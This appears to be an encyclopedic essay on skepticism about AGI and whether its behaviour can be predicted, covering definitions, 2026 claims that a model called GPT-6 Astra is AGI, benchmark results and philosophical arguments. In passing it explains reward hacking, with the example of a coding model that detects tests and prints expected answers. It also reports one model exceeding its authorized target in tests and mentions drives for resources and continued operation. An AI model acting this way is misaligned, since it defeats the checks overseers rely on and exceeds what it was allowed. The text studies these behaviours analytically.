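# Skepticism about AGI and about claims of how it would behave

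## The objection and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, unlike earlier programs that each did one narrow thing, such as playing chess. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people in almost every field they care about. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, adopts his definition. Researchers, company heads and campaigners variously predict that such systems would follow instructions or ignore them, accept a shutdown or resist it, cure diseases or take control from the people who built them.

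The objection to these predictions is that AGI does not exist, so nobody can know what it would do. People who study AGI safety have often granted that it does not exist, so the dispute is over whether its behavior can be predicted anyway. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote that researchers could only guess at the technology, algorithms and structure of a future AGI, but argued that several abstract predictions were still possible.

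### Where the argument comes from

Doubts about thinking machines are older than computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Alan Turing answered her and several other objectors in his 1950 paper on machine thinking. In the 1960s I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. According to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), the mathematician John von Neumann had considered a similar idea in the 1940s and rejected it. Philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle later attacked the whole project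 of machine intelligence, and in 2009 a panel of the main American AI society reported that it was skeptical of both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, dates the term "artificial general intelligence" to 1997 and explains it as a contrast with expert systems, the rule-based programs that worked only in narrow fields. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived the term around 2002 and made it popular. In the early 2000s, AGI was still considered "crackpot stuff", a phrase that HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) takes from a magazine feature on the idea's rise. Companies such as OpenAI adopted the term in the 2010s and have used it in their marketing ever since.

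### How developers make a present-day model

Most of the systems in today's debate are large language models. Developers start with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. They give it a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each number slightly to make the word or fragment that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the network predicts text well and has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the network's prediction error after training to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used.

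The result, a base model, only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions. So developers train it again on examples of instructions with good replies, and on people's ratings of its answers. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, cited the step from the base model GPT-3 to ChatGPT as real progress because the newer models were much less toxic, though they still made things up. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model scored tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. This can lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. In *Good News and Bad News About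 AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) point out that far more primitive machines, such as the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, do it too.

To turn a model into an AI agent, developers put it inside a program that runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for hours or days. Hattiangadi and colleagues describe the mechanics correctly when they say that agents are language models that can output code and have access to software and databases. They add that such systems lack the intentions of a human agent. They may be right, but we can predict that a chess program will protect its queen without knowing whether it intends to.

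Programmers don't write down what the model will do in each situation at any point in this process. Developers find that out by testing, and sometimes from their customers. Everitt and colleagues expected that people might also find AGI's behaviour hard to predict, even if they had its blueprint. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts. It is also a reason to doubt that prediction is difficult only because AGI doesn't exist, since developers are still finding out how the models they already sell behave.

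### Four objections in one sentence

Critics who say that nobody can know what AGI would do may mean any of four things, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

Some mean that there is nothing to examine yet. In a BBC interview quoted by TechSpot, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the demand for safe AGI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had yet invented one. In another interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that engineers did not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system. This is a sound point about engineering, because a safety mechanism has to fit the machine. TIME's editors added, though, that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that led to today's safe aircraft. LeCun has also argued that AI systems will have no drive to control resources or influence others unless people build one in. That is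 a prediction about machines nobody has made, so it goes beyond the agnosticism his comparison suggests.

Another objection is that the concept of AGI is too vague to support predictions. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing for Tech Policy Press in 2025, show how widely definitions differ. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. A profit figure implies nothing about how the system that earned it would behave. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose work Globaia summarises, make the related point that nobody can safety-test a system that is supposed to do anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers a partial answer. A definition such as "performs all tasks at the level of a human expert" is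 coherent even though AI abilities develop unevenly, and forecasters can state exactly what they are predicting and track several abilities separately. This answer defends careful forecasts, but not the many public statements made without specifying which kind of AGI is meant.

The third complaint is about testability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it, as a single black swan counts against the claim that all swans are white. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen raised this complaint in a June 2023 essay, which Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis the people warning of catastrophe were offering and what would falsify it, and said their only answer was that nobody could prove it wouldn't happen. The objection works against some warnings. "AGI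 will one day escape human control" has no date, so no amount of good behaviour can refute it, and if the disaster is human extinction, nobody will survive to confirm it. But a forecaster can fix this by deriving nearer-term claims from the same reasoning, for example that models of a certain kind will cheat on a certain test by a certain year.

The last objection is that claims about AGI are mere speculation. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality" (Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*). Grba defines speculation more exactly, as thinking beyond the facts by combining imagination with extrapolation from available knowledge, and holds that the vagueness of AGI leaves room for unfounded claims. But engineers and economists also extrapolate every day, inferring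 unobserved cases by extending patterns found in observed ones. So by Grba's definition, calling a forecast speculation settles little about its reliability until someone works out how much of it is extrapolation and how much is imagination.

The four are hard to reconcile. A critic who finds the concept too vague to use cannot also be certain that no AGI exists. Monroe (2026) noted with scorn in *The AGI Inquisition* that by September 2026 the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI were saying that the age of AGI had begun.

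The fullest catalogues of such objections come from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes the danger is real. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted several dozen into six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and a miscellany. The nearest match to the objection discussed here is "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", the view that researchers need a superintelligent system to experiment on. "AI Doesn't Exist" sounds similar but is the view that machine learning is only statistics. Yampolskiy replies to the first that the field has produced many publications, which shows that people can do such research but not that it will hold for the systems it is about. His definitions are fairer. He calls doubt about present-day risks "denial" but doubt about superintelligence "skepticism", because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet run the tests.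 Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, regrouped the objections by the mistake each supposedly involves. Under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", they place the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared work on AGI safety to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Both surveys are useful as lists but partisan in their judgments, since a heading of that kind assumes the objection is mistaken.

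### Improbable, or not worth considering

Critics also draw two different conclusions. One is that the feared outcome has a negligible probability, and the other is that people should disregard it whatever its probability. Häggström (2026) distinguished the two in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, in a reply to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi.

Hattiangadi and colleagues draw the first. They argue that because nobody knows how to build AGI, any rational estimate of the chance that it destroys humanity should be "vanishingly slim". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, come closer to the second. Their argument depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. An insurer pricing a driver's risk can look at accidents among similar drivers in the same city.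 Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable set for human extinction through AI, and they conclude that governments should not base policy on forecasters' estimates. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to private decision makers.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument undermines low estimates as well as high ones. Someone who has no basis for saying 10% has no basis for saying one in a million either, so a critic needs further evidence about AI to get from "nobody can know" to "it almost certainly won't happen". To conclude instead that the risk should be ignored, a critic needs a premise about how to act in ignorance. Andrew Ng has supplied one, that the future is too uncertain for such worries to be useful. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that "hard to predict" does not mean "impossible to prepare for". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher,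 similarly told Fortune (2025) that the subject sounds like science fiction but deserves planning anyway. Everitt and colleagues compare AGI to earthquakes, against which a city may strengthen its buildings even when the risk is low. The comparison works better for unlikely events than for events of unknown likelihood, because seismologists can estimate the risk from centuries of past earthquakes.

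### Whether, when and how

Discussions of AGI often combine three separate questions: whether people can build it at all, when it will arrive, and how it will behave. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that people cannot build AGI because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems it would have to reproduce.

Evidence for one claim about AGI need not support another. Some forecasters have estimated the computing power AGI would require by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Even if their figure were exactly right and we knew when chips would reach it, we would learn only when AGI could arrive, not whether it would obey its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates, besides resting on shaky assumptions, do not address loss of control. Likewise, a perfect theory of how AGI would behave would not tell us when to expect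 it.

Claims about the *how* can be about capability or behaviour. A capability claim is about what a system will be able to do, and a behaviour claim is about what it will tend to do. A locksmith can open most of her neighbours' front doors, but they trust her because of what they know about her habits. Most benchmark scores are evidence of capability. One widely used definition of intelligence, which Everitt and colleagues take from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and it doesn't specify which goals. Misalignment, the pursuit of aims that developers or users did not intend, is therefore a matter of behaviour, though capability limits how much harm it can do.

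These distinctions match the points on which experts disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who hold nearly opposite views of the danger, agreed about the current state of the technology and regarded extinction as equally unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

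### What could count as evidence

With no AGI to observe, forecasters have to rely on other sources, such as theory and measured trends. One theoretical example is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Anyone can examine this reasoning without an AGI, but it applies only if AGI turns out to be the sort of agent the theory describes. To measure trends, evaluators track the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Extending that trend leads to a claim about capability, but a claim about behaviour needs further argument.

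Economic incentives are evidence about what companies will choose to build, and so about whether AGI will be an agent. Experiments and incidents with present models are the only direct observations of AI behaviour, but these models may differ from AGI in the respects that matter. The record of past forecasts and the opinions of AI experts and superforecasters (people who have predicted accurately in forecasting tournaments) are mainly evidence about how far to trust the people who interpret everything else.

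For each item on this list, a forecaster has to explain what it would show about a system nobody has built. This means stating the assumption that connects the observed cases to that system and giving some reason to believe it.

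## Whether AGI exists already, and whether it could exist

Some people now say that AGI already exists. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". If they are right, the objection's premise is now false, and anyone can observe how AGI behaves.

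*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a research association with its own journal and conference, found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman was relying on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That is a loose definition, but nobody could test a model against it without first specifying which humans are meant, what the model must be smarter at, and what tools are used. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, raised these questions in Information Age.

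In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that he left this definition out in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that it remained "a hypothetical" until somebody saw one. Huang's firm also sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, which is a reason not to take his word for it, though it doesn't make him wrong. OpenAI was more careful. Its official account did not use the term at the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

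### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society acknowledges that no test for AGI is generally accepted, so it compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. The oldest is Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a person. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. For both, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Taken literally, the Lovelace Test may now be too easy, because developers can rarely trace what a large model writes to any design decision. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Astra would need a robot to attempt it.

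Astra's results on newer benchmarks are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The society judges that such results cover several proposed components of general intelligence but leave others untested.

It also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The warning is fair, since a calculator and a chess program do not add up to a general intelligence. The warning matters less when one model can use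 the others as tools, because the user then has a single system with all their abilities.

Much of the case for Astra rests on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each of its environments is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and that people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Machines are compared with this baseline, so one that stumbles on the answer after thousands of moves scores badly.

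Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the program that shows the model each new state of the game and carries out its moves. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. Astra's best score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long sessions so that earlier work stayed usable. The gap was wider at the "low" setting, which gave Astra less time to reason. There it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. A person who could carry forward only her own notes between moves would probably do worse too.

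Many reports mixed up the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, and GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

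Which of Astra's scores matters more depends on the purpose. The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and only a common setup allows a fair comparison between companies. But for predicting what a system will do once people are using it, the more relevant score is 99.9%, which measures the model together with the software its developer built for it.

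Even a full score would not prove that a system is AGI, as the foundation said when it launched the benchmark, long before any model came close. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games cover a small part of that ability. Their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, unlike most of what people deal with in life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a similar point in comments to Information Age, adding that he was very confident someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

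The foundation had expected that machines might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. It was wrong about the number of actions, since Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Within hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had his own test, from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress.

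*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists the ten tasks in the bet. Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film well enough to know when to laugh, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two call for an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last four are writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

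If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide, and ten separate specialist systems would not count. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Because they set a deadline and a pass mark in advance, the bet is also a counterexample to the complaint that claims about AGI are untestable.

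However, the pass mark is eight of the ten tasks, which probably no human could do. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make "well-educated adult" concrete, but very few well-educated adults could write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. So although passing would be strong evidence that AGI exists, a system that failed might still be AGI.

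*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the day Astra was released, said that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as Marcus knew. Within days, this began to look out of date. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, although those games are simple. Its work on formalizing the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, for which the agreed standard is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. Marcus called Astra impressive. He was especially pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, which he had long said AI would need, but he thought the key question was how robust that ability is outside games.

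### Definitions that give different answers

Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told IEEE Spectrum about a recent panel whose moderator asked when AGI would arrive. One expert said it might never happen and another said it already had. They may have agreed about what current machines can do, because people use "AGI" for several standards.

The standard in OpenAI's charter is economically valuable work. Johnson objects that wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward all affect which work counts as valuable, so a system could meet the standard because the labour market changed. The standard does at least have observable consequences, which Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look for in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which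 pushes rates up. Halperin's rule of thumb, as Roytburg gives it, is that each extra percentage point of growth adds one percentage point to real rates. At the 5% or 10% growth that some AI executives talk about, real rates would be near 10%.

Rates are nowhere near that. They have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of the rise to spending on AI. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases, perhaps because investors had hoped for more. Investors may be mistaken, and even a very able system could take years to change the economy. But interest rates are the right kind of evidence for a definition based on economic value, and they count against Huang's claim.

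ARC Prize's definition is about learning instead, so the answer depends on whether one counts the experience a system gained in training. Astra needs less experience than a person once it is inside a new game, but its developers had already trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, considers this disqualifying. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet and would be more compact than people, having read far less and learned much better. Those last requirements go beyond matching people. Bach is also objecting to how a system acquired its abilities, and a system that learned inefficiently can still replace a worker or cause an accident.

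Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig used a different standard. In a 2023 essay they argued that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world, he concludes that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music, so this would be a poor argument about people. He replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so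 cleanly.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, is not persuaded. He told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is odd, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would match a highly capable person, and AGI usually means matching people. His objection about creativity is stronger, but he would need to say what Astra would have to produce to change his mind.

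Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework also separates breadth from skill, so a system can score high on one and low on the other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a fixed level, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It starts from a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into narrower abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and uses the kinds of tests psychologists give people to measure each ability in AI systems. The results are combined into an "AGI Score" between 0% and 100%. Marcus is one of the paper's many authors. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed something similar with ten faculties, among them attention and social cognition, as Fortune (2026) reported.

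Scoring a system's progress toward AGI as a percentage is more informative than a yes or no, since it shows how far the system has come and where it falls short. But the tests behind the score may not be valid for AI. Psychologists have studied large numbers of people and found that those who do well on a memory test usually have a good memory in daily life. Nobody can assume the same of a language model, which may have practised on thousands of similar questions.

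Astra is plainly AGI by the 2023 standard but probably not by the charter's. Johnson takes this disagreement as a reason to withhold the label altogether, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge by.

### Arguments that AGI is impossible

A few critics argue that no future system will be AGI either. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith made this case in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* defends the same conclusion. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems keep changing, depend on their surroundings and never settle into a fixed set of states, so mathematicians cannot write down a model that predicts them well enough. Because a computer can only run what someone can express mathematically, they conclude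 that no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

The weak point in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the assumption that a machine has to model the brain to match what the brain does. OpenAI's engineers built Astra by adjusting a network until its outputs were good, without writing a model of the brain. The book also has a chapter on why machines will not master human language, but by 2026 people were using language models all day for conversation, translation and drafting. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that fluent output is not mastery. But if a machine can produce the output without the mastery, their argument no longer puts a limit on what machines can do, which is what worries forecasters.

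Landgrebe and Smith agree that a computer can model deterministic, closed systems like the ARC-AGI-3 games, so Astra's result on those games is less useful against their argument than it may look.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method she likes. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a humanlike way a little more often than chance. In symbols, if *s* is a situation, *B* the set of possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the humanlike ones in that situation, the program *A* has to satisfy

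Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε

where the fraction is the success rate of random guessing and ε is a small margin. Van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method for finding such programs would also give an efficient method, with the help of random choices, for every problem in the class called NP. That class includes many notoriously hard puzzles and scheduling problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, the engineer's task is intractable: as the situations grow more complex, the time it takes grows faster than any polynomial. The paper concludes that AI systems built in the near future can at best be "decoys".

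In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, published the same year, Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can learn every possible pattern linking situations to behaviours, but human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be much easier to learn than the hardest ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "humanlike" precisely and take into account that real learning methods favour some patterns over others.

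Guerzhoy's reply seems right, and it has a precedent. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three nodes is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in NP. Engineers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because the cases they meet in practice are not the worst ones. Also, to meet the bar in the van Rooij proof, a program only has to beat random guessing, and existing chatbots do that across a huge range of situations. Either these situations are too simple for the theorem to matter, or human behaviour is not among the hard patterns.

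Other critics deny that AGI is a coherent goal. Mueller calls it an illusion in a 2025 journal article. The name covers many different standards, so he has a point if he means that no single threshold separates AGI from earlier systems. But if there is no threshold, next year's model will be a somewhat more capable version of this year's, and developers have plenty of experience with that kind of change.

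### What remains unobserved

If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that AGI already exists, people have been watching it behave since at least 2023, and it is false that nobody can know what it would do. If Marcus is right that no system yet qualifies as AGI, nobody has observed its behaviour, but researchers can study systems that already do a good part of what it would do. On both views, nobody has yet observed systems more capable than today's, and the practical problem is how much of what researchers learn from one model will hold for a stronger one.

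Behaviour can differ greatly even between successive models. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra, its more capable successor, never did. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from Astra's capability alone, and a forecast for Astra based on Sol's figure would have been badly wrong. Capability can also jump, as it did when the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.43% to 62.7% in about four months. Critics can still argue that inference from present systems fails completely at some point, but they would have to say which new ability makes it fail and why, since the label "AGI" doesn't identify that point.

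## Philosophical arguments about predicting inventions

Some philosophers think that inference from the present always breaks down at one kind of event, the invention of something new. If no AGI exists yet, building the first one would be such an event. Their argument has four steps:

1. To predict an invention in full, a person has to be able to say how it works.
2. A person who can say how it works already has the invention, at least on paper.
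3. An invention that somebody already has is not a future invention.
4. So nobody can predict a future invention in full.

The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but it applies only to predicting an invention in full. A critic who says that nobody can know what AGI would do needs the much stronger claim that nobody can predict anything important about an invention before it exists.

### From Popper to Deutsch

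The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known version in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found the laws of history and to foretell its next stage. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. His support for the middle step was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", as quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*

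Popper accepted that this sentence was not a proof, and he published one in 1982. It concerns a predictor, either a person or a calculating machine, that tries to work out its own future results. The predictor can get those results only by doing the work that produces them, so its prediction always comes too late. Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society of scientists. But people can know a good deal about a result they don't have yet. For example, a student can tell roughly how large the answer to a long multiplication will be before working it out.

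Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects more directly that Popper's middle step is true only by definition, because he counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article grants that the future will bring discoveries nobody expects, but we know that from experience, which also includes discoveries that people did expect.

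The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the standard example in *After Virtue* (1981). A Stone Age forecaster who predicted the wheel and explained what it was would have invented it by doing so. According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, the unpredictability of inventions was one of four reasons MacIntyre gave for thinking human affairs unpredictable. The others were that people cannot foresee all their own decisions, that they try to outguess each other like players in a game, and that tiny accidents can have large effects. These three would make the companies that build AGI hard to predict even if the technology itself were predictable.

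MacIntyre had earlier gone further in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), where he concluded that attempts at scientific explanation in those fields were bound to fail because what they study isn't predictable in the right way. Morrison objected in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972) that if MacIntyre were correct, social science would be impossible. *After Virtue* is more moderate. Dallas Baptist University's outline of the book, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, lists several things MacIntyre thought people could predict, including scheduled behaviour and statistical regularities. A patent office, for example, can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in any of them.

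Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, retold the story of the wheel in *The Black Swan* (2007). In his version, a Stone Age historian has to forecast the wheel or miss most of what is coming, but anyone who can forecast it knows what it looks like and therefore how to build it. Seeing a wheel is almost enough to make one, which isn't true of most inventions. According to Mises Wire, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set. Knowing what it would do was enough to start thinking about how it might affect newspapers and theatres. AGI is more like television than the wheel, since people define it by what it can do.

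The physicist David Deutsch separates prediction from prophecy in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A prediction follows from a good explanation, as the date of an eclipse follows from the theory of gravity, while a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Thomas Malthus expected in 1798 that population would always outrun the food supply, but he left out farming methods not yet invented. By this standard, a date for AGI is prophecy if building it takes ideas nobody has had. Deutsch is still confident that AGI is possible, because he holds that a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. Although this is also a claim about an invention nobody has made, it fits his distinction because he derives it from an explanation.

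### What remains predictable

Popper wrote that his argument ruled out only forecasts that depend on how knowledge grows, and left room for predictions of what will happen under certain conditions, such as those economists make. The arrival date of AGI depends on how knowledge grows, but a conditional claim, such as that a system rewarded for passing tests will turn to reward hacking, depends on it much less. Popper's argument therefore counts more against forecasts of when AGI will come than against forecasts of how it would behave, although the condition in such a claim may never hold if researchers invent a new training method.

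People can also know the limits of machines that nobody has designed. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures between which a heat engine works set a ceiling on its efficiency. In modern notation the ceiling is

efficiency ≤ 1 − *T*ᴄ / *T*ʜ

where *T*ʜ is the temperature of the hot side and *T*ᴄ that of the cold side, both measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work. The formula applies to jet engines, which nobody built until more than a century after Carnot.

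A rough forecast of a complicated system is often possible when an exact one is not. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, notes that no philosopher of social science expects to predict exactly what a group will do on a given day. He discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which two types of household live on a grid and each household moves if too many of its neighbours, say more than 70%, belong to the other type. Nobody can deduce the final map from this rule, but a computer can simulate the moves quickly, and segregated neighbourhoods appear again and again even though the households would accept mixed ones. This kind of forecast requires knowing the rule, and nobody knows what rules an AGI would follow, so the nearest substitute is to test the AI models that lead up to it.

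Popper had a separate argument that poses a bigger problem for anyone who relies on such tests. Farnam Street, a website about decision making, quotes him as arguing that observing one unique process cannot reveal its future, and that even the most careful observer of a single caterpillar would not foresee the butterfly. Biologists do foresee it because they have seen other caterpillars develop. AI researchers have watched hundreds of models develop, but the history of AI is a single process, and nobody has watched another civilization go through it. Forecasters who extend a pattern from present models to AGI therefore need some reason to think that no comparable transformation will happen in between.

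### Hattiangadi's version and Häggström's reply

In a 2026 video clip from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi used a similar argument against fears of AI, which assume that AI will become smarter than people. She said the claim that this is likely by 2030 depends on recursive self-improvement. She argued that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than people, because nobody knows how to build one, and anyone who did know would have done it already. She concluded that the idea is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

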